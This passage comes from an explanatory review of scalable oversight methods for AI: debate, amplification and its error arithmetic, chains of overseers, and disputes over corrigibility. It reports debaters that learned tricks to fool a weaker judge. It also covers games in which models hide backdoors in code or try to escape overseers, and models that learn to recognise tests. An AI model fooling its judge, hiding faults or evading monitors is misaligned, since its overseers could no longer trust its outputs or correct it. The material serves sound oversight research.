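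The advantage of disagreement resolution depended on the judge's strength. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, it beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can learn from the conflict between two arguments, while weaker ones find it easier to follow an agreement. This is a little more evidence for a threshold.

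Disagreement resolution requires very little from the judge. When the models agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether that answer was correct. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. If both models were dishonest or made the same mistake, a judge that nearly always accepts their shared answer would offer little protection.

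### Training debaters to win

Most of these experiments used models that had never been trained to debate. But debate is meant to be a training method, and training could also teach debaters to exploit the judge.

Carro and colleagues describe three experiments in training debaters. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters through self-play improved judges' accuracy. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. This raised accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned tricks that fooled the judge. Also in 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

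The first two results are relevant to the improvement claim because training changed how well the debaters argued. They show that judges can benefit from more skilled debaters, even when some of the extra skill goes into deception. With much longer training, a debater might find more of the judge's weaknesses, and these results don't show that the benefit would continue. The third result compares two training methods, so it supports choosing debate as a method but doesn't show that debate becomes safer as capability grows.

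In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions, starting with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger AI models judged the final subclaims in place of people. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to these verdicts, while the prover learned through reinforcement.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the estimator put nearly every probability close to 50 per cent, even though it had access to the passage. An 8-billion-parameter version took four days to train for 120 rounds and was no more stable.

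Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their evidence on scale is weak because all the models were small and may have been unable to split a question sensibly. They also kept the debates short and didn't measure obfuscated arguments, so the protocol's main promise remains untested.

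## Do errors shrink or build up as amplification is repeated?

The small models that Guan and Hou trained often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it. Amplification also depends on splitting questions in every round. The person may split a question badly, a copy may answer its part wrongly, or training may produce a model that gives the right answers but has picked up some other aim. Christiano's induction works only if all three mistakes stay rare in every round.

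### How mistakes add up

Suppose a question splits into two, each half splits into two, and so on, until the tree has ten levels and 1,023 answers. Suppose also that each answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, and that a single wrong answer spoils the result. The final answer is then right with probability

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36

If three copies answer at every point by majority vote and make mistakes independently, two of them are wrong together only about three times in a million, and the final answer is right 99.7 per cent of the time. With five more levels, the tree has 32,767 answers. The final answer would still be right 91 per cent of the time with voting, but almost never without it.

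But copies of the same model are unlikely to make mistakes independently. The table shows what happens to the tree of 1,023 answers if all three copies make some of their mistakes together.

| Share of mistakes that all three copies make together | Chance of a right final answer |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% |
| All | 36% |

Even if the copies share only one mistake in ten, the failure rate is about thirty times as high as it would be if their mistakes were independent. If they share all their mistakes, voting doesn't lower the failure rate.

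Errors do less damage in some questions than in this example. A count of 60 studies can still be close with a few wrong entries, and a person may notice that two answers contradict each other. The example is more like a long proof or a computer program, where one bad step can make the whole result wrong.

### Errors over many rounds

In amplification, each new model also learns the previous model's mistakes. Suppose a person consults ten copies of the current model in each round, any wrong answer makes the result wrong, and the next model learns to reproduce the results exactly. If the current model is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, the next will be wrong about 1 per cent of the time, and the error rate will keep rising.

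Christiano recognised this problem in 2016 and proposed a step he called reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks one of those with the most votes. In the best case, the result is bad only if two of the three copies are bad. The table compares error rates with and without such a vote.

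| Rounds | No vote, starting at 0.1% | Vote, starting at 0.1% | Vote, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.003% | 13% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.00002% | 86% |

On these assumptions, errors shrink with every round if the starting error rate is below about 0.35 per cent, and grow if it is higher. The case for repeating amplification therefore depends on starting below that rate, and a more capable first model helps if it makes fewer mistakes.

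Training won't copy the results exactly, however. If it adds new mistakes to 0.05 per cent of answers in each round, the error rate in this example settles at about 0.06 per cent. If it adds them to 0.1 per cent, errors build up faster than the vote removes them. The error rate stays below 0.35 per cent for ten rounds, but by the sixteenth round most answers are wrong, so ten good rounds would be weak evidence that the process is stable.

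Christiano also gave several reasons why voting is harder here than in ordinary computing, where every working machine should produce the same output:

- There may be many good answers. If 99 answers are good and one is bad, and copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, the error rate can't fall below 1 per cent.
- The copies must be about equally able. Two people debating a malicious superintelligence would probably lose the argument even though they were in the majority.
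- A long plan may depend on ideas that only its proposer understands. Once the group has adopted the plan, the other copies may be unable to take over if the proposer fails.
- Discussion takes time that the copies could have spent on the problem, so the step makes the system less capable.

Christiano hoped that alternating the two kinds of amplification would increase both capability and reliability. He considered this plausible but far from certain, and accepted that cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach.

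A commenter pointed out that mistakes may also cluster on particular questions. If each copy usually gets a question wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely, as it does with weak judges in debate. Christiano treats such questions as a separate problem.

### What voting needs in order to work

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, set out conditions under which weak models can solve long problems by voting. At each step, a model makes k proposals, critics reject some of them, and a judge compares the rest in pairs, r times per pair. At least one proposal has to be useful, and each comparison has to favour a useful proposal over a useless one with probability at least ½ + σ, where σ is greater than 0. Repeated comparisons must also err independently. Without the critics, the bound for a problem of up to L steps is

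chance of failure ≤ L × (chance that no proposal is useful + k² × e^(−2rσ²))

Suppose there are eight proposals and a single comparison is right 60 per cent of the time, so σ is 0.1. To keep the risk of choosing badly below 1 per cent over 100 steps, the formula requires about 670 comparisons per pair. For 10,000 steps, it requires about 900. A weak judge can therefore supervise very long tasks if its errors are independent.

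Voting can't help at a blind spot, the paper's term for a step where the model never proposes anything useful. If one step in 1,000 is a blind spot, a 100-step problem fails about 10 per cent of the time, no matter how many proposals and votes the system uses.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested this kind of selection on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0 per cent of them in one attempt. It produced at least one correct repair for 79.0 per cent of the tasks in eight attempts, and for only 79.2 per cent in 16. When the selection method chose among the eight repairs, the system solved 76.4 per cent. For 89 per cent of the tasks it still failed, none of the eight repairs was correct, so better selection could have solved few more tasks.

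Giving the judge more information also helped. With attempts from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, letting the judge read the rest of the code raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of tasks solved from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent. In another test, a judge that tended to prefer wrong answers gave worse results than using no judge.

These experiments mostly involved choosing between finished answers, so the claim about long chains of steps depends on the proof. The experiments also measured whether the work was correct, but a model with the wrong aims could still repair software correctly.

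### Do different models make different mistakes?

Developers could try to get independent votes by using models from different companies. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much the errors of two such models overlap. They gave 3,957 safety-related questions to 416 people and to versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The tasks included spotting dangerous plans by AI agents and telling whether a model was lying.

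On the questions set aside for testing, the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. Between people and a model, it was 0.41. Each model was wrong about 35 per cent of the time, so a correlation of 0.60 means that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about three times in four. If their errors were independent, it would be about one time in three.

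Some of this overlap comes from questions that are hard for everyone, and the researchers deliberately chose question sets that models often got wrong. Still, the result shows that a second company's model is far from an independent check. People's errors overlapped less with the models' errors, so adding a person to a panel should help more than adding another model.

The researchers couldn't get much of this benefit. Majority votes by three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and Sonnet 65.3 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78.0 per cent of the time. Across 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures, the best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers in each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better single source.

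### Can people split real questions?

Factored cognition means solving a problem in small pieces, each handled by someone who sees little of the rest. The 2018 amplification experiments avoided the hardest part, working out how to split each question, by using a program written to do it.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that any problem a computer can solve has a suitable split into subtasks. In their design, a model can pause, hand a subtask to a fresh copy of itself and receive only the answer. For a calculation of T steps, each copy needs to hold the original input plus an amount of text that grows with the logarithm of T, so making the calculation a million times longer adds only a fixed amount of text per copy.

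The proof doesn't show that the split is practical. The split may require an enormous number of calls, and each has to return the right answer, so mistakes could build up as they do in the tree of 1,023 answers. Each copy still has to read whatever part of the input its task requires. The researchers trained models to solve logic puzzles and evaluate Go positions on a four-by-four board. The models did better with recursion, but they had learned from worked examples that showed how to divide the search.

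Shi and colleagues tried splitting on less tidy questions and partly reversed the roles in amplification. Gemini divided each task into subtasks and answered the ones it was confident about. People could edit those answers and had to supply the missing ones. Gemini then combined all the answers into a final answer for them to review.

| | People alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
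| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Although people did slightly better overall, they did worse where oversight matters most. They improved on questions that Gemini could answer by itself, but corrected far fewer of its mistakes. They also recognised dangerous agent plans less often, and their accuracy on detailed plans fell from 89.7 to 84.9 per cent.

One likely reason is that people had little left to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks. It measured its confidence by answering each subtask several times and checking whether the answers agreed. A mistake it made every time would therefore look like a confident answer, and people would see it as a suggestion instead of an open question.

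The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the differences. They also tested only one way of splitting tasks, and a person who chose the subquestions, as in Christiano's design, might stay more alert. But the result is worrying for amplification, because breaking a question into easier parts doesn't help if people accept wrong answers to the parts.

### Chains of overseers

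*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tries to put numbers on a whole chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The researchers treat each link as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and rate the players with Elo scores. In this system, which comes from chess, the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other:

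P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in eleven. In each game, a model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. It also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. The researchers had many models play one another and worked out how skill in each game rises with the general rating. They used those trends to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the final system had a general rating 400 points above the first overseer's.

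| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one hidden killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault deliberately hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played crisis | Overseer | 9.4% |

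The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The estimates fall further as the final system gets stronger, and the estimate for debate approaches 50 per cent.

These estimates use the best number of links for each game. More links mean smaller gaps between overseer and opponent, but every link has to succeed. For example, suppose an overseer succeeds 50 per cent of the time against an opponent 400 points stronger overall, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating in the game. With two links of 200 points, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four links of 100 points, each succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 per cent of the time. Moving in very small steps is therefore not always safer. If developers had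 to repeat a process that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the chance that every repetition succeeds would fall below half after seven repetitions.

In these games, the balance between overseer and opponent depended on the task. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents did better mainly because more of their hidden faults worked, not because working faults were harder to spot. In Wargames, more capable opponents were no better at escaping, but more capable overseers were better at stopping them.

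But the games can't show how often real oversight would fail. The researchers told the models to act as villains, and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person. Talking about an escape in a role-play is also much easier than carrying one out. The researchers ran games only for single links and calculated the success of longer chains by assuming that the links were independent. But if an overseer misses a flaw, the model it approves may miss the same flaw in its successor. The overseers also only had to win a game, but in amplification they must help train a successor that is safe to use as an overseer.

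### Can good parts make a bad whole?

Even if every copy answers well and every step works as intended, the combined system might pursue aims that none of its parts has. Yudkowsky raised this objection to amplification in 2018 with a variation on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. In Searle's version, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce fluent Chinese replies, and the room as a whole seems to understand something the person doesn't. Yudkowsky argued that a bureaucracy of decent people could likewise run a dangerous program without knowing it, because their good intentions can't guide a system if none of them sees what the whole is doing.

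Yudkowsky asked how agents who could each learn no more than algebra in a day would together invent an advanced optimisation method. He suspected they could do it only by mechanically running an algorithm they didn't understand. Yang and colleagues' proof supports this worry, since it shows that a problem can always be split by simulating a computer one step at a time. Nobody would learn from a single step whether the program was harmful.

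Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever will win people's approval. He wants to start with weak agents that do none of this and combine them in ways that add ability without adding such a search. He agreed that amplification fails if the combined agents end up running a harmful search. He thought the disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be broken into parts, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would help resolve it.

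Yudkowsky also doubted that training would copy the team's aims. If you ask for a program that solves a Rubik's cube, you can easily check that it solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending a radio signal. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would have no such extra behavior, but an imperfect copy that people can't tell from the original might still have any flaw they can't detect.

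Imitating a person perfectly may also be harder than outperforming them. For example, building a program that beats a great Go player is easier than building one that plays exactly like that player. Yudkowsky therefore feared that developers would need a very powerful and possibly dangerous learning system before amplification could begin.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He hoped for imperfect copies whose errors would make them less competent but not malicious. To get them, a smarter overseer would inspect a weaker model's internal workings, and developers would search for situations in which the model might behave badly. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either step proved impossible.

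In November 2026, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, consider training on human ratings only a temporary fix, because it rewards models for high scores instead of teaching them to help people.

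### The dispute over the corrigibility basin

Christiano expects errors to shrink mainly because a corrigible system tries to get its own mistakes corrected. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that people and AI systems can correct only the mistakes they notice.

The post compares AI development to building a new kind of cargo ship that you can test only on a lake. You would soon fix the leaks and the steering, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests won't reveal rust, or bolts that fail only under extreme stress. To prepare for these, you need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The storm stands for the point when an AI system has done years of research, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals.

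On this view, repeated correction works well at first and then stops helping, because it removes only the faults that developers can see. If they train a model against examples of its bad behaviour, the behaviour may disappear while its cause remains, and they lose the evidence that something was wrong. Greater capability makes this worse if it helps a system recognise tests.

A corrigible system might report faults that its developers miss, but according to the post, it too can only guess how it will change. A person may follow a habit for years and drop it as soon as they examine it closely. An AI system that changed this way would have nothing to report beforehand, and afterwards it may no longer want to help.

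In the comments, one reader asked why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the system notices a change and reports it while it still wants to help. The author accepted that this could happen in some cases, for instance if a system gradually came to believe that its overseer knew less than it did. Another reader pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, over a long period of doubt.

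The strength of the objection depends on how many changes are gradual and how many are sudden, and the post offers no measurements. Its author thinks the iterative path is almost certain to fail, and bases this estimate on imagining flaws that would pass every test. The author admits that this method could overestimate the danger, since anyone looking for flaws will think of many unlikely ones, and agrees that better tools for examining models would improve the odds somewhat.

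Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, argues in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that even if the basin exists and the system reliably moves towards what its overseer wants, the overseer may be wrong about what is good. People can be too sure of an ideology, choose advisers who always agree with them, or be unprepared for arguments that an AI has designed to persuade them. A perfectly corrigible system could help them carry these errors into the future.

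According to Dai, corrigibility is safe only if people with such a system would eventually correct their own values. That would require a second basin of attraction, around human values. But if that basin is broad, a system that learns people's values directly could also start with errors and end up with the right values. Christiano's argument that corrigibility is the safer target would then be much weaker.

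One reply is that corrigibility at least keeps people's options open, while a system that learns values directly might make its first guess permanent. Dai answers that overseers who don't want to hear opposing arguments could make their own mistakes permanent. Another commenter suspects that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others, so that people would reach good values only if they were careful enough. Dai doubts that they will be, given how few people study the question. Dai's objection shows that amplification could lead to a bad outcome even if it preserved the overseer's aims perfectly, but it doesn't show that errors grow from one model to the next.

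*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) defends part of Christiano's idea. The author doesn't believe that the amplification loop, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), could produce a superintelligent system, but thinks an agent guided by its overseer's approval might still be safe.

The agent's behavior depends on when it consults that approval. An agent that wants a high rating at the end may brainwash the person giving the rating, but one that goes by what the person would think of that plan now will reject the plan. The post compares this to pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise but wouldn't want to win it by tricking him, because Alex can imagine what Hugh would think of the trick.

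This shows that such a motive can exist in an intelligent mind, although people sometimes deceive those they admire. But no person can review every plan an AI considers, so the system needs a learned model of the person, which may be wrong. Even a perfect model can't judge a plan that depends on physics the person has never heard of. A commenter added that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. The author replied that the post offers an example of a kind of motivation worth understanding, not a plan for aligning AI.
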